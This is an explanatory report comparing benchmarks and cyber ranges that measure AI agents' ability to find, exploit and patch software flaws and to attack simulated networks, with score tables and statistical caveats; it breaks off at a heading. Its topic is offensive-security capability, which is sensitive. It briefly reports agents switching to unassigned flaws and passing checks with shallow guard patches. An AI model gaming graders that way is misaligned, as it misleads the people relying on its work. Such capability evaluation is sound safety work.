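*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) covers more of this work, with 920 tasks from 139 projects. It shares several authors with CyberGym. In the "end-to-end" setting, the agent receives the code and the tools to build it, but no description of the vulnerability. It must find a vulnerability, produce an input that triggers it and repair the code. In the easier "patch-only" setting, the agent also receives the crashing input and the error report, and only has to repair the code.

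A repair has to do more than stop the crash, because deleting the faulty feature would also stop it. The team had an AI agent find and run the tests each project's developers had written, and a human expert checked that these tests covered the code around the bug. This was hard to do at scale, and 615 of the roughly 1,200 bugs the team could reproduce made it into the first version of the benchmark.

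The end-to-end grader works in stages. It checks that the agent's input crashes the original program, that the agent's repair stops the crash, and that the developers' tests still pass. An agent that gets this far has succeeded by the benchmark's main measure. One more check then runs the original OSS-Fuzz input on the repaired program, to see whether the agent fixed the bug that the task was built around. These are the results on all 920 tasks, with a limit of 90 minutes and, except in the last row, $10 per task:

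| Model and harness | Patch-only | Found a crash | Repair passed the tests | Also fixed the original bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Once these models had found a crash, they nearly always produced a repair that passed. GPT-5.4's score fell only two points between finding the crash and repairing the bug. Finding the bug was the harder step, and the previous generation of models was worse at it. On the first 615 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3% with the crash supplied and 19.2% without it.

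The last two columns show that GPT-5.4 found and fixed some bug in about two-thirds of tasks, but the intended one in fewer than a quarter. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 22 points when any real bug counts and less than 2 when only the intended one does. Shi and colleagues' main measure counts any real bug, which makes sense for a security team that wants its software fixed. However, old versions of a program can contain many bugs, and the 920 tasks average more than six per project. An agent might find the same easy bug in several versions of one program and get credit each time. The stricter measure avoids that but gives no credit for finding a real bug elsewhere in the code.

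Some repairs passed every check even though the agent had only added a guard at the point of the crash and left the underlying cause in place. Shi and colleagues describe these as a small fraction, and recommend that a person review any AI-written patch before it is used.

A benchmark built on newer bugs can avoid both memorised answers and a crowded leaderboard. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) takes its tasks from bugs reported after the period CyberGym covers. In 60 tasks the agent has to crash a program without a description of the bug, and in another 56 it has to repair a program. The grader compares the repaired program with the developers' fixed version on hidden inputs, instead of using the developers' tests. On November 5, 2026, a model called Wonder led with 80.4%. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the skill.

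### Bugs that someone paid for

CyberGym-E2E and CyberBench still depend on crashes. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) designed *BountyBench* to cover a wider range of flaws and give some measure of how much each one matters. They used bug bounties, which organisations pay to outsiders who report security problems. The benchmark has 25 real systems and 40 bounties worth between $10 and $30,485. A bounty shows that someone thought the flaw worth paying for, but the amount also depends on who is paying.

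One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Its code didn't verify who owned a project, so a user could delete one belonging to another organisation. Exploiting this flaw doesn't cause a crash, so Zhang and colleagues had to write a check specific to it, which tests whether the project is gone from the database.

Each bounty yields three tasks, and all of them use the comparison between patched and unpatched code:

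- In a Detect task, the agent looks for any flaw in the system and writes an attack that demonstrates it. The attack must work on the current version and fail on at least one version with a known flaw repaired. An attack that visibly damages the system, for example by taking the server down, also counts.
- In an Exploit task, the agent receives the bounty report and must carry out a specified attack, which has to work on the current version and fail on the patched one.
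- In a Patch task, the agent repairs the code. The grader's own attack must then fail while the system's normal functions keep working.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents and gave each up to three attempts per task. "Custom" in the table means a simple harness based on the one from Cybench.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
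| Codex, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern resembles the one in CyberGym-E2E. Agents could often repair or attack a flaw once they had the report, but they rarely found one by themselves. The best Detect score, 12.5%, is five bounties out of 40, with up to three tries at each.

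The three coding agents at the top of the table were much better at repairing flaws than at attacking. But o3-high's repair rate varied with the harness, from 35% in the custom one to 90% in Codex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools designed for editing code gave the coding agents an advantage on Patch tasks. If so, the imbalance reflects the harness more than any general tendency of AI to favour defenders.

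The Patch scores also look different when measured in dollars. Codex with o4-mini repaired 36 of the 40 flaws, and the bounties for those 36 totaled $14,422. That is less than half of the largest single award, so the most valuable flaw must have been among the four it missed.

BountyBench is much smaller than CyberGym because preparing each system and its tasks by hand took up to tens of hours. This manual preparation also limits the Detect grader, which can compare an attack only with flaws that the researchers have already added and repaired. An agent would score zero if it found a new way to read another customer's data without disturbing anything the grader monitors.

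## Tasks that ask an agent to build a working exploit

Even random fuzzing can crash a program. A crash shows that something has gone wrong, but the attacker has only stopped the program. To run their own code, they have to turn the error into control over what the program does next, usually despite several defences. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, call building the exploit "an entirely separate skill", because it requires a detailed understanding of how the program organises its memory.

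CyberGym can't measure whether an agent can build a working exploit, because its sanitizers stop a program at the first memory error, which is where an exploit would begin. *ExploitGym* reuses many of CyberGym's bugs, but it first had to rebuild every program without sanitizers.

Some older benchmarks, including Cybench and BountyBench, ask for exploits, but they are small, and most of their targets are puzzles or web applications. For a long time, models also had little exploit-building ability to measure. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the strongest models could barely build exploits even with most defences turned off. In April, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The company's researchers instead had the model look for new flaws in real software and attack them, which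 showed what it could do but produced no score to compare with other models. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared in May.

### Sixteen steps towards control

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these bugs, even though they are already public.

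The agent gets a description of the bug, the developers' fix and the full source code, but no input that triggers the bug. It has 300 turns. V8's normal defences stay on, including a sandbox that isolates the memory holding a webpage's own data, so that a bug there doesn't give access to the rest of the program.

ExploitBench divides the path to a full exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers, with Tier 1 at the top:

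| Tier | What the agent has to demonstrate | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the faulty code | 2 |
| 4 | Its input triggers the bug, for example by crashing the program | 3 |
| 3 | It can locate, read or change data inside the sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | It can locate, read or change data outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | It can redirect the program and run code of its own | 2 |

A program checks each capability separately, with no human or AI judge. For Tier 4, it mainly compares how the vulnerable and patched versions respond. For the higher tiers, it gives the agent's code a new challenge, such as returning a random number that the program has just placed in memory. It repeats the challenge three times with the memory arranged differently, and the agent gets credit only if its code succeeds every time.

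An answer copied from a published write-up, or from the agent's own earlier attempt, therefore fails. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 429 submissions with hard-coded memory addresses, none of which earned credit. The check doesn't stop models from applying general methods they learned in training, as a human expert would, and Lee and Brumley saw them do so. Under the three-out-of-three rule, an exploit that works only two times in three also earns no credit, even though some attackers would use it.

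As in CyberGym, the agent can try any number of inputs within a run, but here it keeps credit for every capability it shows at any point.

### The best tier and the average

Lee and Brumley tested nine models and gave each three attempts at every bug in each variant of the test. The main variant uses the same simple harness for every model. A second variant adds prompts to keep going or wrap up, and a third, which they ran only with GPT-5.5, replaces the harness with OpenAI's Codex. These are the results for five of the models in the main variant, showing the number of bugs on which at least one of the three attempts got that far:

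| Model | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the benchmark had counted only the last column, every model except Mythos Preview would have scored zero. The tiers show that Haiku 4.5 rarely got past reaching the faulty code, while GPT-5.5 came close to a full exploit. On one bug, GPT-5.5 demonstrated every capability except running its own code.

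The best tier shows how far a model gets in the best of three attempts. The ExploitBench leaderboard also lists the average number of capabilities per attempt, and the two scores can rank models differently. Suppose agent A demonstrates all 16 capabilities on one attempt at a bug but only the five in Tiers 4 and 5 on the other two, while agent B demonstrates the nine in Tiers 3 to 5 every time. A's best tier is 1 and B's is 3, but A averages 8.7 capabilities and B averages 9. An attacker with time for three attempts would prefer A. Although B never escapes the sandbox, it is slightly ahead for someone interested in what a typical attempt achieves.

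The average also weights every capability equally. Tier 2 has five capabilities and Tier 1 has two, so an agent can gain more points by showing several kinds of access outside the sandbox than by taking over the program.

Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 bugs, or 44%, but that figure is a pass@3, which counts a bug as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Lee and Brumley report that the median among those 18 bugs was two successful attempts out of three. That median implies between 28 successes (one on each of eight bugs and two on each of the other ten) and 44 (two on each of ten bugs and three on each of the other eight). Its pass@1 across all 123 attempts was therefore between 23% and 36%.

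More attempts raise the figure. Cheng and colleagues count 21 bugs, or 51%, when they combine the main variant with the one that adds prompts, for a total of six attempts per bug.

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study that uses ExploitBench, reports the share of individual runs that reach Tier 2 or higher. This measure keeps some of the detail of the tiers without combining several runs into one result. Mythos Preview reached Tier 2 on 21 of the 41 bugs when Lee and Brumley counted the best of three runs on each bug, but in only 41 of its 123 individual runs (33%).

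Accounts differ on who ran these tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided credits for using its models but was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models and that Lee and Brumley verified the results.

ExploitBench had 41 bugs in a single piece of software, which also limited how much improvement it could measure. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score, so the test could not measure any further improvement, and OpenAI has since rebuilt it with recent vulnerabilities.

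### More targets, graded pass or fail

ExploitGym covers a much wider range of software. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs and code libraries, 185 involve V8, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the developers' fix. It has one attempt and two hours to run code on a separate target with privileges it isn't supposed to have. In the main test, several standard defences are off, including V8's sandbox.

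To pass, the agent has to capture a freshly generated flag. Unlike ExploitBench, ExploitGym gives no credit for getting part of the way.

Nobody knows how many of the tasks can be solved. Some bugs can crash a program but can't be used to take control of it, and most of the tasks have no known exploit to show that a solution exists. Across all the experiments in the original study, including some with a six-hour limit, agents solved 239 different tasks. An agent that scores 17% could therefore have solved a much larger share of the tasks that are solvable, and a score of 100% may be impossible.

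An AI judge also has to confirm that the agent used the flaw in the task description. To test two models as judges, two researchers independently examined 59 successful attempts and agreed on 58. GPT-5.5, working in Codex, gave the same verdict on all 58. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code, matched 56. Its only errors were to accept two of the 28 exploits that used a different flaw. For most models, both judges graded every success and people settled the disagreements, but only the Claude judge graded the two models that Anthropic tested, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If it wrongly accepted the same proportion of Mythos Preview's exploits that used a different flaw, that model's official total of 157 is about five too high. This estimate is rough because it is based on two errors, but it is small compared with the effect of requiring agents to use the intended flaw.

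### Two totals for the same attempts

Mythos Preview captured 226 flags across 898 tasks. The judge accepted 157 of the flags as exploits of the intended flaw, and the model captured the other 69 in some other way. The same attempts score 17.5% under the official rule and 25.2% if every captured flag counts.

| Model | Used the intended flaw | Captured the flag by any route |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 226 (25.2%) |
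| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 210 (23.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 65 (7.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 36 (4.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (1.3%) | 18 (2.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (0.8%) | 9 (1.0%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.4%) | 11 (1.2%) |

When any route counts, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 falls from 37 tasks to 16, because GPT-5.5 took another route more often. Opus 4.7 is ahead of GLM-5.1 under the official rule and behind it when any route counts, but both totals are too small for either ordering to mean much.

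*ExploitGym* gives two reasons for its stricter rule, which ties each task to one flaw. First, the rule gives every model the same problem to solve. Old versions of a program often contain several flaws, and a model may already know about some besides the target. Second, the rule suits a defender who has just received a bug report and wants to know how dangerous that bug is.

The larger total seems more relevant for estimating what an attacker could do, because an attacker can use any bug that works. The researchers' reading of the records showed that agents had often noticed a more useful flaw near the one they were studying and switched to it. In a few cases, an agent gave up on the assigned bug and searched the program for a new one. Finding a flaw without a description is arguably more impressive than exploiting the assigned one, but the official score counts it as a failure. However,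 some of these flaws may be well known and long since fixed. The agent could have recalled those from training, and they wouldn't work against up-to-date software.

Both totals were measured with the standard defences turned off. When the researchers turned the defences back on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved under the official rule, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21.

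The defences clearly stopped many of the attacks, but they probably don't explain the whole drop. An agent that solves a hard task once may fail on the next attempt even if nothing has changed, so some of the 157 would have failed in any rerun. The researchers also didn't retry the tasks each model had failed the first time, and it might have solved a few of them on a second attempt. Running every task several times with the defences on and several times with them off would give a fairer estimate.

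Scores from the two benchmarks are not interchangeable. OpenAI considers ExploitBench the harder one because it leaves more defences on and gives the agent less information about the flaw (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Yet Mythos Preview scored 44% on ExploitBench and 17.5% on ExploitGym. Even on ExploitGym's V8 tasks, it succeeded on only 17 of 185 (9%) with the defences on. The extra attempts on ExploitBench explain some of the gap. The choice of bugs may matter more, since many of ExploitGym's V8 bugs came from automated fuzzing, and those proved less exploitable than the ones people had reported.

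### The ExploitGym record

OpenAI has published several higher ExploitGym scores since May. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, according to Neowin. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 42.4% for Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, the security-trained version of Astra, scored 48.5% in November, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

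The table keeps together the scores that were published together, and gives the success rule and the time limit where known.

| Published | Scores | Success rule | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview 17.5%, GPT-5.5 13.4% | Intended flaw | 2 hours |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview 25.2%, GPT-5.5 23.4% | Any route | 2 hours |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5%, GPT-5.5 25.95% | — | — |
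| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 42.4% | — | — |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1% | — | — |

The scores in the table aren't directly comparable, so the rise from 17.5% to 48.5% in six months doesn't show that performance nearly tripled. GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% in June, or 233 of the 898 tasks, nearly twice the 120 it had solved in May under the official rule. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference of 113 tasks. If the June figure counts exploits by any route, the gap from the comparable May figure is only 23 tasks. If it counts only exploits of the intended flaw, some other condition, perhaps a longer time limit, must have helped the model a great deal.

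The Cyber models raise a similar problem. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5-Cyber directly with its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, in August, the newer model did better. But GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5% in June, and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored only 32.1% in November. By the time of the August comparison, OpenAI had moved ExploitGym to a new internal implementation with tighter security, after the break-in at Hugging Face. If the November test used the same implementation, GPT-5.5-Cyber would probably have scored below 32.1% on it, so at least seven points of its June score would have come from the test conditions.

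No whole number of solved tasks out of 898 gives 48.5%, since 435 gives 48.4% and 436 gives 48.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks. A model can also change while keeping its name. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

Comparisons within a single announcement are safer. GPT-6 Cyber leads GPT-5.6 Cyber by 16.4 points, or about 147 tasks on the full set, which is far too many to attribute to chance. The 6-point gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra is harder to interpret, because it shows how much the extra security training added only if OpenAI tested both models with the same implementation, limits and success rule.

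### Counting stolen money

Anthropic's SCONE-bench scores agents in dollars instead of by pass rate. Its targets are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds. The agent has to find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that steals from it, in a simulation on the researchers' own computers. The score is the total value of the funds it takes, using the exchange rate from the day someone robbed the real contract.

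Cheng and colleagues ran a version with 12 contracts whose real-world exploits became known after January 1, 2026, later than any tested model's training data. They gave each model eight attempts per contract and counted only the best one. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the second-highest model.

That lead depends heavily on a few contracts. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and Cheng and colleagues attribute most of its lead to this. Of the other models, only Opus 4.7 could exploit a contract called truebit, and none could exploit one called makina.

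Ranking agents by the money they take can give the opposite order to ranking them by pass rate. If ten of the contracts held $100,000 each and the other two held $10 million each, an agent that emptied all ten small contracts would take $1 million and have a pass rate of 83%. An agent that emptied a single large contract would take ten times as much with a pass rate of 8%. The dollar total is closer to what the victims would lose, but it is a poor measure of how often the agent succeeds, and the amount in a contract doesn't show how hard its flaw is to exploit.

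It also makes trends fragile. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the amount of money Anthropic's models can take has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. But with only 12 contracts, a new model could double its predecessor's total by exploiting one more contract that held enough money.

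## Simulated networks and real targets: few tasks or no planted flaw

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine. To steal a company's customer records, the attacker typically has to find passwords on the first machine, use them to get into others, and repeat this until they reach a machine with access to the data. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent has to carry out this kind of attack from start to finish.

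AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles and later began building its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that it made the change because the puzzles lacked, among other things, realism, complexity and a good equivalent of the monitoring that defenders use.

A range, or simulated network, is a single task that can take days, and evaluators usually run it about ten times. A score of 30% on a range means that the agent finished the same task in three of ten attempts, whereas 30% on Cybench means that it solved 12 of 40 different tasks. Because many range runs stop partway, evaluators also report the average number of attack steps completed per run.

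### Thirty-two steps through a small company

AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small corporate network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent has to steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. The agent can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so the harness condenses earlier parts of the record during the run.

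Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved further into its development.

| Model and version | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 5 | — |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | — |
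| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | — |

Anyone quoting a result for "Mythos Preview" therefore has to say which version. GPT-5.5 and the first version each finished three of ten runs, and the second version, which also went to Anthropic's partners, finished six, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Chance could easily produce a gap that large with only ten runs each. But the second version also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and the first had never completed it, which is other evidence that the second is better. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, but the first version got stuck in the office network, so its failure is little evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

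The average number of steps can hide differences between a model's runs. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 in total. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18. That isn't far above Opus 4.6's average of 16, even though it compares Mythos Preview's worst seven runs with all ten of Opus 4.6's. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its three complete runs.

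In a long attack, a small difference in skill can also produce a large difference in the pass rate. Suppose every step had the same chance of success and a single failure ended the run. An agent with a 96.3% chance of success at each step would finish all 32 steps about 30% of the time (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30). At 98.4% per step, it would finish about 60% of the time, or twice as often. Real agents can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so these figures aren't estimates of how reliable the models were.

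*AgentCyberRange*, which covers several ranges, also reports large differences between runs of the same agent. In its tests, agents struggled with the long chains of actions that follow an initial break-in.

Repeated runs are useful only if each starts from the same state. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. RAND is concerned about real systems that haven't been fully cleaned up after an attack, but the same thing could happen in a cyber range if the evaluators didn't reset it properly, which would make later runs easier than the first.

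The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say how it would do against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months designing, building and securing with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range.

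The simulated network in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate account systems for the corporate, management and research sections. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection (software that watches a computer for malicious activity) runs automatically.

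The agent starts on a computer with standard security tools and a network connection, but no company account. It must take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. It proves this by recovering the flag, which is the main administrator's password in the scrambled form the system stores.

AISI planted a vulnerable path in its earlier ranges for the agent to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, and the agent had to work out whether there was a way in.

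| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release version | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The pass rate went from zero to 100% between one generation of models and the next, so it already can't distinguish the two Astra models. The two still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra.

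GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run is missing because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving it out is reasonable, since the agent didn't cause the problem. However, a two-day run has more time to hit a technical fault than one lasting a few hours, so interrupted runs may tend to be the slow ones. Counting the missing run as a failure would give a pass rate of 92%.

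*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes the five hours in its headline from a single run. The article reports that this run, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a comparable company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would have made the models refuse some of the work, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the public versions to do. No security team, human or AI, responded to alerts. Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software had no patches from September 2026 onwards.

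The network was also small, with no cloud services, real employees or forgotten old systems. That makes it unlike most companies' networks, but not necessarily easier to attack, since old systems and careless employees often give an attacker extra ways in. Zorz adds that, in AISI's view, a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results.

AISI also misconfigured a router in the range, which let the agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, a step AISI had intended to require.

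More runs can't correct an error like this, because every run uses the same network. The 12 successes are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably break into Zero Energy as AISI built it, but they don't show how often it would have succeeded from the intended starting point. Even for the network as built, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about three in four. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same router, the mistake didn't make the range trivial, because that model still failed every time.

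### Many tasks or many runs

An evaluator with a fixed number of attempts can spread them over many tasks or repeat a few tasks many times. The best choice depends on what the score is supposed to estimate.

Suppose the evaluator draws n tasks at random from a large pool and runs each one m times. Let B be the variance of the agent's true success rates across tasks, and let W be the average variance between runs of the same task. As an estimate of the agent's average success rate over the whole pool, the score has this standard error:

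standard error = √(B / n + W / (n × m))

Extra runs shrink only the second term. If the evaluator uses a single network, n is 1, and B stays at full size no matter how many times the agent attacks that network.

For example, take an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks in the pool and 10% of the time on the other half. B is then 0.16 and W is 0.09. With 120 attempts to spend, the evaluator's options look like this, with standard errors in percentage points:

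| Design | Error for one task's success rate | Error for the average over the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 120 tasks, 1 run each | 30 | 4.6 |
| 10 tasks, 12 runs each | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| 1 task, 120 runs | 2.7 | 40.1 |

A broad benchmark with one run per task gives a fairly good estimate of an agent's average performance but very little information about any particular task. Many runs on a single range can show that an agent is reliable on one long job, which matters a great deal to the owner of a similar network, but not how the agent would do on a different network. Even the 40-point figure assumes that the evaluator picked the network at random, and nobody picks ranges that way; AISI, for example, designed Zero Energy to be hard.

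Evaluators have an incentive to repeat runs on existing ranges rather than build new ones. Another attempt at Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra costs roughly $168 in model fees, while another range of the same kind could take months to build. AISI had only two ranges at the time, so it left them out of its time-horizon estimates.

### Ten scenarios and two ways to count them

Irregular's CyScenarioBench falls between these extremes. Its designers study real attacks and map the choices the attackers had and what each choice required. *CyScenarioBench* explains that they then build new networks around these maps, so that a model can't rely on having read about the original incident. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive. In others, it must find a password in a recording of a meeting. Monitoring tools respond to what the agent does. Irregular keeps the scenarios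 private.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and if each scenario counts equally, it averaged about 66% on those nine.

Irregular doesn't report how many tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least once, and that number can't be worked out from its average success rate. The fair comparison is between the two models' averages, 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing Astra's "nine out of ten", which counts tasks solved at least once, with Sol's average would greatly exaggerate the difference.

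The gap was smaller on Irregular's "Atomic Challenges", a set of 22 narrower tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on both. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, could do some individual tasks well but solved no CyScenarioBench scenarios. Doing well on separate tasks evidently didn't guarantee that a model could combine them into an attack.

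One skill, evading detection, has barely changed. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 49% on tasks that test it, GPT-5.6 Sol 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. This skill would matter most on a network with defenders watching and ready to respond, but neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had any.

### Real products with no answer key

Irregular's other suite, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware, including phones, routers and databases. Irregular plants no flaws in them and doesn't tell the agent where to look. Each challenge sets the agent's starting position and a goal. For example, the agent might start with access to a phone's browser and have to read the phone's contacts. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, every challenge also has a hidden flag.

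GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular doesn't state how many attempts the models had at each challenge, so these could be single-run results or counts of challenges solved at least once in several attempts. Some challenges use old versions of products with known flaws, so the totals combine discovering new flaws with exploiting known ones.

GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws. One, in a widely used database, let it run its own code on the server. Another, in a browser's JavaScript engine, also let it run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

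Irregular doesn't know in advance how hard a challenge is, because it has no solution to examine. It predicts the difficulty from features such as the product's complexity, its defences and how closely other researchers have studied it.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions were not very accurate below the Elite tier. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results were nearly the same on all three lower tiers. Irregular advises against concluding much from a single challenge, since the prediction may be wrong or the agent may have been lucky, and recommends looking at results across the whole suite.

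Results from different dates aren't comparable either. Irregular reports the flaws that models find, and the manufacturers can then fix them, which may block the route that solved the challenge. A flaw can also become public, so that a model can look it up instead of discovering it. Irregular therefore saves dated snapshots of the suite, but it warns against comparing a June run with a September run even on the same snapshot, because public knowledge of the products changes in the meantime. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot.

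Failures are the hardest results to interpret, because the agent may have lacked the skill or the product may have had no flaw that would get the agent from the starting position to the goal. ExploitGym has the same problem with bugs that may not be exploitable, but there the agent is at least told that a flaw exists. If 100 of the FrontierCyber challenges were impossible, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on the rest would be 68% instead of 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's would be 27% instead of 15%. GPT-6 Astra's rate would still be about two and a half times as high, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than either percentage.

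Irregular records partial progress, so failed runs still provide some information. For example, a website shouldn't be able to find out which apps are on a visitor's phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably found a real flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

No such clue can prove that a challenge is impossible, but a single success proves that it can be done. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, it would have been unclear whether the model was too weak or the network had no way in. The Astra models' successes showed that there was a way in. There is no such evidence yet for FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, so the two zeros in that row may reflect the limits of the models, the strength of the products, or both.

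## How uncertain one pass rate is

If Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview through CyberGym's 1,507 tasks again, the model probably wouldn't score exactly 83%, because its results on a few tasks would change. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance. An evaluator can calculate it from a single run, but its meaning depends on whether the score is meant to describe only those 1,507 tasks or a wider class of similar ones.

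### The standard error of a single run

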